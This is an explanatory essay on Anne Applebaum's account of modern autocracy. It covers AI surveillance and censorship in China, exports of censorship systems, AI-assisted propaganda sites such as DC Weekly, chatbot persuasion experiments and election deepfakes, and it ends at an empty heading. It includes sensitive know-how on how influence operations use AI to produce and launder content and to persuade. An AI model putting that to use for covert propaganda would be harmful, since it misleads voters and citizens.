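# Anne Applebaum on AI, deepfakes and information control by autocracies

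## What is Applebaum's account of modern autocracy, and where does AI fit in?

Anne Applebaum is an American historian and journalist who studies how dictatorships take power and keep it. She is a staff writer at the American magazine The Atlantic and is known for her histories of Soviet rule, including *Gulag* (2003), *Iron Curtain* (2012) and *Red Famine* (2017). Her 2024 book *Autocracy, Inc.* is about present-day autocracies, meaning states whose rulers govern without independent courts, free media or an opposition able to replace them. In it, she discusses artificial intelligence only briefly, as a tool such rulers use to watch their citizens and spread propaganda. What she thinks AI changes depends on what she thinks these governments are trying to do.

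### A network without an ideology

Applebaum was using the name "Autocracy, Inc." before her book came out. In Democracy Paradox's *Anne Applebaum on Autocracy, Inc*, a 2023 podcast interview, she explained that she had wanted a metaphor for the dealings between Russia, China, Iran, Venezuela and Belarus, countries with no shared texts, common foreign policy or common idea of a good society. The Soviet bloc had at least professed one ideology. These governments reminded her more of companies, each with its own business and each ready to work with the others when it benefits from doing so. They do share one domestic interest, which is to crush or contain their own democratic opposition.

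Much of the cooperation is financial. In *Anne Applebaum on Autocratic Threats Around the World* (2024), another podcast interview, from the National Constitution Center, she described state-linked companies in one dictatorship investing in those of another, and rulers who hide stolen money in offshore accounts that Western bankers and lawyers helped to set up. She also pointed to the trade in surveillance technology, and to the North Korean ammunition and Iranian drones that Russia uses against Ukraine. Autocracies share propaganda too. Applebaum reports in *The New Propaganda War* (2024), an Atlantic essay, that in 2023 Telesur, a network that Venezuela runs with Cuba and Nicaragua, took stories directly from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, including one about American military drills in Armenia. When the opposition in Belarus looked close to winning in 2020, Russia sent police reinforcements,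 along with journalists to run the Belarusian state media.

Her most frequent example is Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, whose unpopular government ruined the economy and faced a capable opposition, yet stayed in power. In The Irish Times' *Autocracies are pushing so hard because they feel threatened internally, not externally* (2024), she attributed its survival to Russian arms, Chinese investment and Cuban surveillance technology. Maduro had also lost an election, and the opposition had the documents to prove it, by the time of The Jordan Harbinger Show's podcast *Inside the Fortune 500 of Modern Dictatorships* (February 2025). In that podcast, Applebaum also named Iran as one of his helpers. Iran and Venezuela have almost nothing in common except oil and sanctions, and they help each other get around the sanctions.

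In *After the End of Naivety*, a review of the book, Ferenc Laczó finds the idea that such cases form a network intriguing but the description of it surprisingly sparse. He wants to know who the key actors are, who cooperates with whom and how, and how the network has grown. The objection is fair. Venezuela and Belarus show that autocrats rescue one another, but the company metaphor is so loose that a deal between two dictators confirms it, while the lack of a deal doesn't count against it.

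### Why they attack democracy abroad

Alexei Navalny's movement in Russia campaigned against corruption, the protesters in Hong Kong for democracy and the women's movement in Iran for rights. Applebaum argues that rulers in all three places see the language of these movements as the biggest threat they face. Her best evidence is Document No. 9, a 2013 internal memo of the Chinese Communist Party. It lists seven perils to the party, starting with "Western constitutional democracy" and including universal human rights, independent media, independent courts and civic participation. It instructs party leaders to push back against such ideas inside China and around the world.

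She dates the same fear in Russia to 2004 at the latest, when Ukrainians took to the streets against an attempt to steal a presidential election for the candidate Vladimir Putin backed. Putin has treated such protests as foreign schemes ever since. Applebaum thinks he is wrong. In her view, people protest because they have no legal way to remove their rulers, and they talk about rights because those ideas are their best hope of justice.

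Repression can deal with the people who talk this way, but in her view it cannot remove democracy's appeal. China watches its citizens more closely than almost any other state, yet its pandemic lockdowns set off the angriest protests in many years in the autumn of 2022. In Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest, people sang the national anthem in public, emphasising the line about those who refuse to be slaves. Clips spread widely, presumably, she writes, because the filters did not flag the anthem as dissent. She concludes that a state which cannot stop its citizens from being drawn to democracy has to discredit the idea itself, above all in the countries where it has flourished.

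The reasoning is plausible, but the protests of 2022 are not good evidence for it, because the campaign abroad was well under way by then. Telesur dates from 2005, the Chinese-linked broadcaster StarTimes started up in Africa in 2008, and Russians were running fake American social media accounts by 2016. Document No. 9 is better evidence, because in it the party itself ties dissent at home to hostile ideas from outside.

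A motive also doesn't explain why these efforts succeed. Applebaum grants that none of them would work without local people who share the goals, and that foreign propagandists only amplify existing movements. Laczó goes further and asks whether the trend has more to do with China's record of raising living standards, and with democracies that have grown more unequal without doing much for their average citizen.

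### From the radiant future to the fire hose

The Soviet Union promised its citizens a better world, with posters of clean factories, abundant produce and muscular tractor drivers meant to inspire enthusiasm and hope. Applebaum says this propaganda backfired because people could compare the posters with what they saw around them. Most of today's autocrats make no such promises and instead tell citizens that their leaders may be corrupt but everyone else's are too, and that democracy brings chaos and decay. Someone who believes this has no better world to fight for and little reason to take part in politics.

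A study that Applebaum cites found that negative news about Europe appeared on Russia's three main television channels, all state-controlled, an average of 18 times a day between 2014 and 2017. Some of the stories were invented, such as one claiming that European governments were taking children from straight families and giving them to gay couples. The true ones served to make daily life in Europe look frightening. Abroad, the aim is to divide people. In *Anne Applebaum and the Discreet Charm of Autocracy*, a 2026 interview with Il Bo Live, she said that Putin's regime doesn't need outsiders to love Russia: "It simply wants us to hate one another."

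The change is less complete than this suggests. North Korea still holds huge parades in the Stalinist style, and China has real economic growth to boast about. In *Organized Against Democracy*, a WNYC radio interview from May 2024, Applebaum called Russia's version of autocracy entirely nihilist but said the Chinese still present theirs as a way to become wealthy. She may also overstate how new the attack on ideas is. In the book she writes that Stalin's regime smeared Trotsky as a traitor, while modern autocrats also smear their opponents' ideas. Laczó doubts that Stalinists left their opponents' ideas alone, and finds the claim odd from a historian who knows that period so well. It does seem new, though, that autocrats often smear their opponents without promising anything themselves.

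Autocracies also lie differently now. Soviet leaders tried to make their falsehoods seem real and grew angry when anyone accused them of lying. Applebaum illustrates the newer approach with Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which Russian-controlled forces shot down over Ukraine in 2014. The Russian government denied responsibility and then put out several explanations, some plausible and some absurd. It blamed the Ukrainian army, the CIA, and a plot in which someone had filled a plane with dead bodies to fake a crash and discredit Russia.

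These stories cannot all be true, but they don't have to be for the tactic, known as the fire hose of falsehoods, to work. Applebaum describes it as working by exhaustion. A person who hears so many explanations begins to suspect that nobody can know what happened. Someone who doesn't know what happened is unlikely to join a democracy movement or listen when others talk about political change, and ends up taking no part in politics. In Oliver Darcy's *Journalist sounds alarm on dangers of propaganda*, a CNN analysis, she added that constant lying also makes people doubt journalists, institutions and science. Debunking a single story therefore does little to weaken the tactic, since it never depended on anyone believing that story.

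An obvious lie can also demonstrate strength. During Syria's civil war, officials described the country as a tourist paradise. Applebaum told The Jordan Harbinger Show that a ruler who can say such things on television without anyone contradicting him makes people afraid.

It is harder to tell whether the fire hose leaves people apathetic, and Applebaum offers no survey showing that it does. Speaking to the National Constitution Center about another false Russian story, that there were American bioweapons laboratories in Ukraine, she admitted that the impact of such a story is very hard to measure. The polling she cites on that story counts people who believed it, so it doesn't measure apathy.

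### Good and evil, or a grey world

Laczó thinks Applebaum's account of rulers who poison the idea of democracy turns more than occasionally into a "Manichean" tale of good against evil. He quotes her claim that autocracies want a global system that benefits "thieves, criminals, dictators, and the perpetrators of mass murder".

In interviews, Applebaum has repeatedly resisted dividing the world into democracies and autocracies. She told Democracy Paradox in 2023 that she disliked the division, partly because of countries like India, which holds elections but looks more and more like a one-party state. She would rather see coalitions form around particular problems, such as stolen money. A year later she told the National Constitution Center that hers was "not a black and white argument". She pointed out that Vietnam is a dictatorship with no particular interest in overthrowing American democracy,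 while autocratic habits are growing inside the United States and Europe. By 2026 she was describing "a grey world".

Laczó credits Applebaum for these passages. In the book, she places the division between democratic and autocratic forces inside countries, which he counts among its more nuanced points. His complaint is therefore more about her rhetoric than her view of how the world is divided, and as a criticism of her rhetoric it is fair. In Michigan Public's *Expert on dictators warns* (2024), a set of highlights from a national radio interview, she says there is no James Bond-style secret room where the leaders meet. Yet her essay ends by describing Russia, China and sometimes Venezuela, Iran and Hungary as working with Americans to discredit democracy and get Donald Trump elected. In the National Constitution Center interview five months later, she places Hungary among the countries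 in between.

### What she has said about AI

AI is a small part of Applebaum's account. She mentions it in two sentences of *The New Propaganda War*, which is about 8,000 words long. In the first, about surveillance, she writes that every advance in AI has brought China closer to a system that can eliminate words such as "Tiananmen" from the internet, and with them the thinking that leads people to protest. The second is in a passage on Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, who thought the United States was less prepared for foreign interference in the 2024 election than it had been four years earlier. One reason given is that authoritarian propaganda campaigns have become more sophisticated "as they begin to use AI". The wording is Applebaum's, though she may be paraphrasing Warner, and she doesn't name any campaign or AI system.

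Applebaum told WNYC that the essay is an excerpt from *Autocracy, Inc.* Harbinger picked out a passage in the book about predicting political dissent from people's online activity, while Laczó's long review of the book does not mention AI.

She often discusses technology without naming AI. Speaking to Democracy Paradox in 2023, she discussed Pegasus, Israeli spyware that the Polish government had put on its opponents' phones, and the surveillance technology that China sells to countries like Zimbabwe. In October 2024 she said that modern technology had, for the moment, worked in the autocrats' favour, citing surveillance, the structure of the internet and cheap drones.

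Applebaum made her plainest remark on AI in February 2025, when Jordan Harbinger asked how a state could predict dissent. She described how the Chinese authorities combine what people write online with street cameras, travel, spending and electricity use. She said AI makes a lot of this "much easier", because one can trace how ideas spread and whom people listen to. The host's summary on The Jordan Harbinger Show's page gives AI a larger role, listing it as one component of a technology that can potentially predict dissent. Applebaum described catching dissent early as the point of the system "over time", and said AI makes the work easier.

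There is even less on generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request. The main document is the World Justice Project's *Anne Applebaum x Maria Ressa during WJForum 2025*, a conversation in Warsaw with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate behind the news site Rappler. The organisers' introduction credits both women with explaining how generative AI fractures societies, but in the transcript Ressa makes the points about it. She says that the AI summaries in Google's search results keep readers from reaching news sites. She also talks about deepfakes, which are recordings or images made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they never did. One deepfake of Ressa sells cryptocurrency, and another tells people with diabetes to throw away their insulin. Applebaum talks about technology companies' algorithms, which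 she says have fractured public space and made it hard to know what is true. After that she mostly asks questions, so a quotation on deepfakes from the event is almost certainly Ressa's.

When Applebaum speaks of AI, the danger she describes comes from the people who use it. Usually they are autocrats and their propagandists, but she warned listeners of The Jordan Harbinger Show that American technology companies have many of the same capabilities in theory, and could turn them on Americans if they worked closely enough with the government. Much of the public debate about AI concerns systems that might escape human control, but she does not raise that possibility in the essay, in the conversation with Ressa, or in her interviews with Harbinger and the National Constitution Center.

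## Does AI surveillance make autocracies more secure?

In 2000 President Bill Clinton told an audience at Johns Hopkins University that innovation and political empowerment would inevitably go together in a knowledge economy. The audience laughed when he said that China's attempt to control the internet was like "trying to nail Jell-O to the wall". Applebaum retells the scene because, she writes, nobody believed at the time that China would succeed.

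China's Great Firewall is a system of blocks and filters that keeps internet users in the country from seeing forbidden material. Forbidden terms include "Tiananmen", "1989" and "June 4", which all refer to the army's killing of protesters in Beijing. On The Jordan Harbinger Show, Applebaum said the firewall consists of many different things, including bans on words and control of social media forums. People keep finding ways around the bans. Some wrote about Winnie the Pooh when they meant the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, until the censors banned Winnie the Pooh too. Applebaum added that the state leaves some posts up because it wants to know what people think.

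### From censorship to prediction

Applebaum's main example of surveillance beyond the internet is Xinjiang, the region where China's Uyghur Muslims are concentrated. The state has forced people there to install "nanny apps", which scan their phones for forbidden phrases and unusual behaviour. People can arouse suspicion by downloading a virtual private network, which gets around the firewall, or by staying offline. A household that uses too much electricity can also arouse suspicion, because it might be hiding a guest. The authorities also use voice recognition and DNA samples to track Uyghurs.

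Predictive surveillance combines data on people's behaviour to identify likely dissenters before they act. Harbinger called it "mind reading" when he asked Applebaum about it, but her answer was about watching what people do. She gave the example of a group who have intense conversations, use a lot of electricity and meet somewhere offline. Together, these facts might point to a political cell. A high electricity bill alone proves very little, and a computer can notice one without AI, but the system becomes more powerful when it joins many such records.

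Applebaum claims in her essay that AI is bringing China closer to eliminating the thinking behind protest. Evidence that AI prevents protests would support only part of this claim, because police can break up a meeting without changing anyone's mind.

A system can also be oppressive without predicting well. *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), discusses the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, software that helps police in Xinjiang decide whom to watch and arrest. Early versions misidentified some people and wrongly classed others as high risk, yet police had orders to follow the software without question.

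### Facial recognition and protest

The best evidence that AI helps autocrats comes from a study of facial recognition in China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined whether police bought the technology in response to unrest, and whether it then reduced unrest. They compared 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news media reported between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts.

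Police bought more AI and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

The technology's effect on unrest was harder to measure. Police buy facial recognition where they have had trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look like a cause of unrest. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but doesn't depend on what the police buy. They worked out from 18 weather measures which conditions made unrest more likely, especially on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. They then checked whether the same conditions led to less unrest in places where the police already had more facial recognition.

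An increase of one standard deviation in police AI, a typical difference between places, cut the effect of protest-friendly weather on protests by about a quarter. The same increase in both AI and cameras cut it by half, while cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect. This makes it less likely that the result arose simply because well-run places buy more technology and also have fewer protests.

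Going by the paper's standard errors, the true reduction from police AI could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Police purchases, unlike the weather, are not random, so heavy buyers may also differ in ways that the tests missed. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI. Still, they measured an effect on unrest, while most writing on the subject only describes the equipment. Their result supports a modest version of Applebaum's claim, that AI makes people less likely to protest, but it isn't evidence that people no longer want to.

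The study also counts against Clinton's other prediction, because it found that spending on repression helped to fund innovation in this industry. Companies that won police contracts after local unrest produced about ten more software products within two years, an increase of almost half, and some of these were for commercial customers. The companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

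According to a Reuters review of more than 2,000 court cases, the Russian authorities first used facial recognition to find people who had joined demonstrations. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they began using it to intercept protesters on their way. An interview with the political scientist Steven Feldstein, in a 2023 series with the Human Rights Foundation, opens with this review. Intercepting protesters is a narrower task than predicting dissent, because the police can use cameras to look for people whose faces they already have on file.

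### AI in censorship and the courts

By 2025 China was using AI for much of its online censorship as well as for facial recognition, according to a report by Ryan and colleagues that had funding from the Human Rights Foundation. The AI scans huge amounts of material, flags possible violations and deletes banned posts within seconds. Chinese law makes companies censor their own users, so the technology giants Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship tools to smaller firms.

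People still handle what the software does badly, including satire, coded speech and posts in languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. The researchers reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found employers asking for "political acumen" and a sense of which news might become sensitive. The researchers expect better AI to reduce this dependence on people. Companies have little commercial reason to build language models that can monitor Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, but the state is already paying for them.

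Besides deleting posts, platforms now push risky ones down the search results or show them to fewer people, while promoting material that praises the party. This makes official views look more popular than they are and critics look more isolated. In an interview with CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, the report's lead author, Fergus Ryan, calls this use of generative AI "informational gaslighting" (*The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*, 2026). Of the recent evidence, this comes closest to Applebaum's idea of a system that prevents certain thoughts. But Ryan and his colleagues describe how the platforms work and don't measure whether users change their minds.

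Prosecutors in Shanghai also use AI software called the 206 System to estimate how dangerous a suspect is to society. Two academics with inside access found that decisions on arrest and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors don't tell the defence what data or models produced the results. In a related system, a prosecutor who wants to drop a case against the software's recommendation has to explain why and fill in an approval form.

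It's unclear how much security this adds. Chinese courts already convicted 99.7% of defendants in 2024, and Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI worsens existing threats to defendants without clearly creating new ones. They also rely heavily on procurement records, state media and company advertising, which are much better evidence of what officials want than of what works. CNN's coverage of the report listed predicting public demonstrations among the state's uses of AI, but this doesn't mean the predictions are accurate.

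### Selling the system abroad

Applebaum told Harbinger that a government like Zimbabwe's might want China's surveillance systems because it could then know where people in its capital are at any moment. She also said that no other country appears to have used the systems with as much sophistication as China, and that many governments buy street cameras for harmless reasons, such as preventing crime.

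Seven months later, much better evidence of such exports came out. Earlier evidence had been circumstantial or uncertain. InterSecLab, a research group, analysed more than 100,000 leaked documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company with links to a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Geedge had contracts to build systems resembling the Great Firewall for Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and one country that the researchers couldn't identify. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall*, operators in Myanmar reportedly monitor as many as 81 million connections at once.

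The leak also suggests that buyers need less skill than Applebaum's remark implies. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports that Geedge employees manage the systems remotely from China and share data on the clients' internet users with students at the laboratory. Software updates can give foreign clients features that the company first tested inside China, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*. A government that can't build a firewall can therefore have a foreign company run one, but it has to let that company see its citizens' data.

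These products mostly inspect and block internet traffic, so they are better evidence that China exports censorship and monitoring than that it exports predictive AI. In the Human Rights Foundation interview, Feldstein pointed out that American, European and Israeli companies also sell surveillance tools, and that autocrats are eager to buy from whoever will sell.

### The protests of 2022

Applebaum nonetheless writes that surveillance "provides no guarantees", citing the 2022 protests against China's lockdowns. Many of the young people who gathered in Beijing and Shanghai had never been to a demonstration and had no memory of Tiananmen. People also protested in Xinjiang, despite the nanny apps and the DNA samples.

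She is guessing that the anthem clips spread because the filters missed the dissent in them, and censors may have had other reasons to hesitate before deleting the national anthem. The blank sheets of paper that protesters held up in several cities are a clearer case. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) note in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that the sheets signalled dissent without any forbidden words. On December 7 the government announced its most sweeping easing of restrictions since the pandemic began, but it also detained or pressured some of the protesters. Surveillance did not prevent the protests, but the party stayed in power.

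Anastasopoulos and Lian think failures like this are built into prediction. Any system that labels people as risky needs a threshold. If it is low, the police harass and anger many innocent people, but if it is high, they miss real opponents. Dissidents are also rare, so even an accurate system will flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a system is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will catch most of the ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police can ignore the alerts, which makes the system useless, or spend their time investigating them.

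The arithmetic is right, but Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say that no amount of computing power can change it. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, there would be about 100 false alarms, which a police force could easily check. Better AI can't remove the trade-off, but it can make it much less severe. False alarms also do a government little harm if their victims can't fight back, as Xinjiang shows. Their stronger point is that people adapt. They invent new slang, leave their phones at home and stop doing whatever the system looks for, so past behavior becomes a poor guide to what they will do next.

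Iran's experience fits Applebaum's warning too. The government installed AI-driven street cameras to catch women who break the compulsory dress code, but many women kept defying it. In January 2026, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. Even with the cameras, the regime still needed mass violence to stay in power. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute its survival to live ammunition and foreign militias, with a death toll that may have passed 30,000.

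### Can AI mislead the rulers?

AI might make autocracies less secure, as Farrell, Newman and Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022). Every government needs to know whether its policies are working. Democracies learn this from elections, the press and open complaints. Autocracies suppress all three, so they have long relied on substitutes such as petitions and secret opinion polls. AI looks like a better substitute because rulers could use it to learn what people want without the risk of letting them speak freely.

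AI surveillance in autocracies learns from unreliable data, because citizens hide their opinions and officials falsify figures to protect their careers. The system will therefore give rulers a false picture, which they may trust because it looks objective. If they act on it, for example by arresting more members of a group they already distrust, the arrests become new data that seem to confirm their suspicion. Democracies have biased algorithms too, but people there can expose them and protest.

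Farrell later described the article's arguments as "plausibility claims". His *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) reports that Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student, tested a similar idea. Yang used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and a model that a Chinese company used to score posts for political sensitivity. Self-censorship badly weakened the AI because people avoid dangerous language in normal times, so the model has few examples of what they might say in a crisis. Giving it more censored posts hardly helped.

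Yang also found that the model became significantly more accurate when it learned from Chinese-language posts on Twitter, which was not censored. Autocracies can therefore use other countries' free speech to improve their censorship, although people who write on Twitter may not think like those who stay behind the firewall. The posts that China's censors deliberately leave up, which Applebaum mentioned to Harbinger, may help rulers in a similar way.

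The argument also applies better to some kinds of AI than to others. A model that infers people's opinions becomes less accurate when they lie about politics, but facial recognition doesn't, because it doesn't depend on what people say. A government can therefore get better at catching protesters without understanding why people protest, which may be why *AI-tocracy* and Yang's test support different conclusions.

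A reader who commented on Farrell's post doubted that the ignorance matters much, because the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without especially good data on public opinion. It has relied on local officials and informants, and that may go on working. This is a good argument against expecting bad data to bring the party down, but bad information can still do great harm. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system for reporting diseases. Farrell and colleagues recount that when a similar illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials didn't use the system. They punished the doctor who raised the alarm and kept telling Beijing that there were no new cases.

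## Does generative AI make propaganda and election deepfakes more powerful?

Applebaum wrote in 2024 that authoritarian propaganda campaigns were becoming more sophisticated "as they begin to use AI". In the same essay, she described the material that autocracies had been spreading since 2016, before they began using AI, as mostly unsophisticated but cheap and quick to change.

Applebaum doesn't explain what AI adds to propaganda. Her essay doesn't mention deepfakes or say that AI lowers costs. The closest example is a group of Chinese accounts that used the symbols of Donald Trump's movement and posted fake images of Joe Biden in prison clothes, but she doesn't say how the images were made. She describes in much more detail how a false story gets from a government to the public, which makes it easier to see where AI could help.

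### How a false story travels

On February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, stories about biological warfare began to spread online. Russian officials said secret American-funded laboratories in Ukraine had been experimenting with bat viruses. An American Twitter account with links to the QAnon conspiracy movement repeated the story, and the hashtag #biolab passed 9 million views. Twitter suspended the account, which belonged to a veteran of the Army National Guard, but people kept posting screenshots. The conspiracy site Infowars ran a version of the story. On Fox News, Tucker Carlson played clips of a Russian general and a Chinese spokesperson repeating the claim, and demanded that the Biden administration tell Americans what was going on.

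Xinhua, Telesur, Iran's Press TV and the Russian network RT carried the story to other countries. It also appeared on sites that hid their connection to Russia, a practice known as information laundering. One such site was Yala News, an Arabic-language outlet with 3 million followers, a London address and a news team in a suburb of Damascus. It posted a video claiming that Ukraine planned to infect migratory birds and send them into Russia. Russian state media had already published that tale, first in Russian and then in Arabic.

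The Russian operation Doppelganger imitates news outlets that people trust. A company within it registers web addresses that resemble the real ones, such as Spiegel.pro instead of Spiegel.de, and has created more than 300 sites. Links to these sites make social media posts look credible to people scrolling quickly. The operation also seems to have produced fake NATO press releases, in the same fonts as the real ones, about a plan to send Ukrainian paramilitaries to France to put down pension protests.

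Generative AI makes much of this work cheaper. It can write the articles, translate them, fill a cloned site with news and invent people to post the links. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency needed a team of 400 to publish almost 1,000 items a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. An investigator at Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer such services.

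AI can't supply Carlson's audience, though, or viewers who already distrust their government. Meta called Doppelganger the most persistent covert Russian operation it had seen since 2017, yet its analysts saw little sign of real users spreading the fake news sites, CyberScoop reported. Another pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, makes fakes with free AI tools and emails them to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers, asking whether they are real, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. This tactic makes sense if even a debunking brings the fakes more attention than they would otherwise get.

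The biolabs story spread widely nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Applebaum writes that the campaign "worked", and cites a poll in which a quarter of Americans believed the story. But the poll can't distinguish people the campaign persuaded from those who were ready to believe such a thing anyway.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

The best evidence on what AI changes comes from DC Weekly, a Russian-linked site that adopted it partway through its life. The site posed as an American news outlet and listed invented journalists. Until September 2023 it copied articles, mostly from RT and the American right-wing site The Gateway Pundit, and replaced the source's name with its own. It then began using an OpenAI language model to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, could date the change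 because the site sometimes published the model's notes by mistake. One note described the article as favouring Republicans and Trump and showing Democrats and Biden in a negative light. Other notes scored stories by importance, which suggests that AI also helped to choose the articles.

The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier earlier period. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so comparing with those months would have exaggerated the effect. The operators may also have changed something else at the same time.

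Wack and colleagues also conclude that the site covered a wider range of topics. Their main measure, entropy, is higher the more an article mixes topics, and its average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But a site could cover many more subjects, one per article, without raising that average. A more telling change is that the operators could now use mainstream articles, because the model could add the slant that the originals lacked.

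To test persuasion, the researchers showed articles about the war in Ukraine to 880 American adults, choosing ten from before the switch and ten from after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main point. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. AI therefore gave the operators more propaganda of about the same quality. Stanford HAI, a research institute, describes an earlier experiment with 8,221 Americans that compared real Russian and Iranian propaganda with AI-generated articles. Wack and colleagues see their result as support for that experiment's finding that the two are comparably persuasive.

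Most of the rewritten articles were probably there to make the site look real. DC Weekly existed mainly to launder more than a dozen invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption. One claimed that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. AI made the site easier to disguise, but the operation still needed Americans with followers to spread the story.

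### Chatbots that argue back

Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model, and with the newer GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, more than a third of the effect remained.

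Tailoring messages to each voter, which many people fear will make AI persuasive, added less than one point. The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to use facts and evidence. That instruction also made the most persuasive models less accurate. The share of accurate claims by one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods don't seem to explain the persuasion, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more convincing.

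Propagandists don't need the best models for this. The researchers took an open model small enough to run on a laptop and had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This made the small model at least as persuasive as OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A government could do the same without going through an American company's safeguards.

Newer models are better at persuading people in text conversations than the best human debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters moved people's views by about 8 points, and AI moved them by about 13. The gap remained after the debaters had eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the same AI, and it closed only when the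 AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a person. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

These experiments leave little doubt that AI can persuade people who are paid to talk to it. But a propagandist first has to get someone into a long political conversation, which the 2025 paper calls a critical bottleneck. This may be getting easier, since campaigns and covert influence operations now reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters. The experiments also measure how far people move towards a particular view, so they don't test the fire hose of falsehoods, which is meant to make people stop looking for the truth.

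### Deepfakes in elections

Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake audio clip spread online that seemed to implicate the pro-European politician Michal Šimečka in election fraud. His party lost to that of Robert Fico, who was friendlier to Russia, and some commentators called it the first election swung by a deepfake. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that the clip's effect is unclear, and that distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia were already common in Slovakia. The clip's timing is weak evidence that it caused the defeat.

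In 2024, up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. Calvet-Bademunt cites this case alongside European commissioner Věra Jourová's warning that deepfakes of politicians could be "an atomic bomb". The calls show that a fake can reach many people, but not how many did not vote because of it.

The most widely quoted count of such cases is 215, across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. It comes from *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE). That report counted political uses of generative AI of any kind, including voter targeting, and describes 69% of them as harmful. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, however, describes all 215 as deepfake disinformation.

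The panel found incidents in four-fifths of the countries. Because it gathered them from media reports, it will have missed uses that no journalist noticed, and harmless uses are less likely to make the news. The 69% is therefore a poor guide to how campaigns use AI in general. The panel also says in a press release about the report (IPIE, 2025) that AI's impact on particular elections remains difficult to measure.

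Simon and Altay think fears about AI and elections are overblown, because people come to elections with party loyalties and identities, and there is far more political material than anyone has time to read. They cite a review of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans voted for in general elections. If professional campaigns can barely change votes, a fake from an unknown account probably won't do much better. Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* reports that researchers likewise found no conclusive evidence that AI content changed the result of any major election in 2024.

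This seems hard to reconcile with experiments in which chatbots shifted opinions by 13 points. Part of the explanation is that an advert gets a few seconds of attention, while participants in the chatbot experiments typically spent around ten minutes on one subject. The experiments were also mostly about policies, on which many people have weaker views than on parties. Simon and Altay's argument is therefore convincing for adverts and viral fakes, but less so for long conversations with AI.

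It also applies mainly to democracies, as they acknowledge. Applebaum's essay describes African students who repeated Russian claims that Ukrainians were Nazis, in places where local outlets often carry Chinese state news. People there may be just as careful about whom they trust and still get propaganda from a source they have good reason to consider their own.

American campaigns used AI much more in the 2026 midterms. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found more than 220 adverts with AI-generated material, most of which didn't disclose it to voters, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). Republican campaigns and their allies made more than 80% of the adverts, according to The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms*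 (2026) describes one "hyper-real" advert that showed a Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". Unlike the Slovak clip, adverts like this have paid airtime, so they don't depend on strangers sharing them. Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) reports that no federal rule covers the use of AI in political adverts and that the effect of the AI adverts was still unknown in late October.

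### Doubting real evidence

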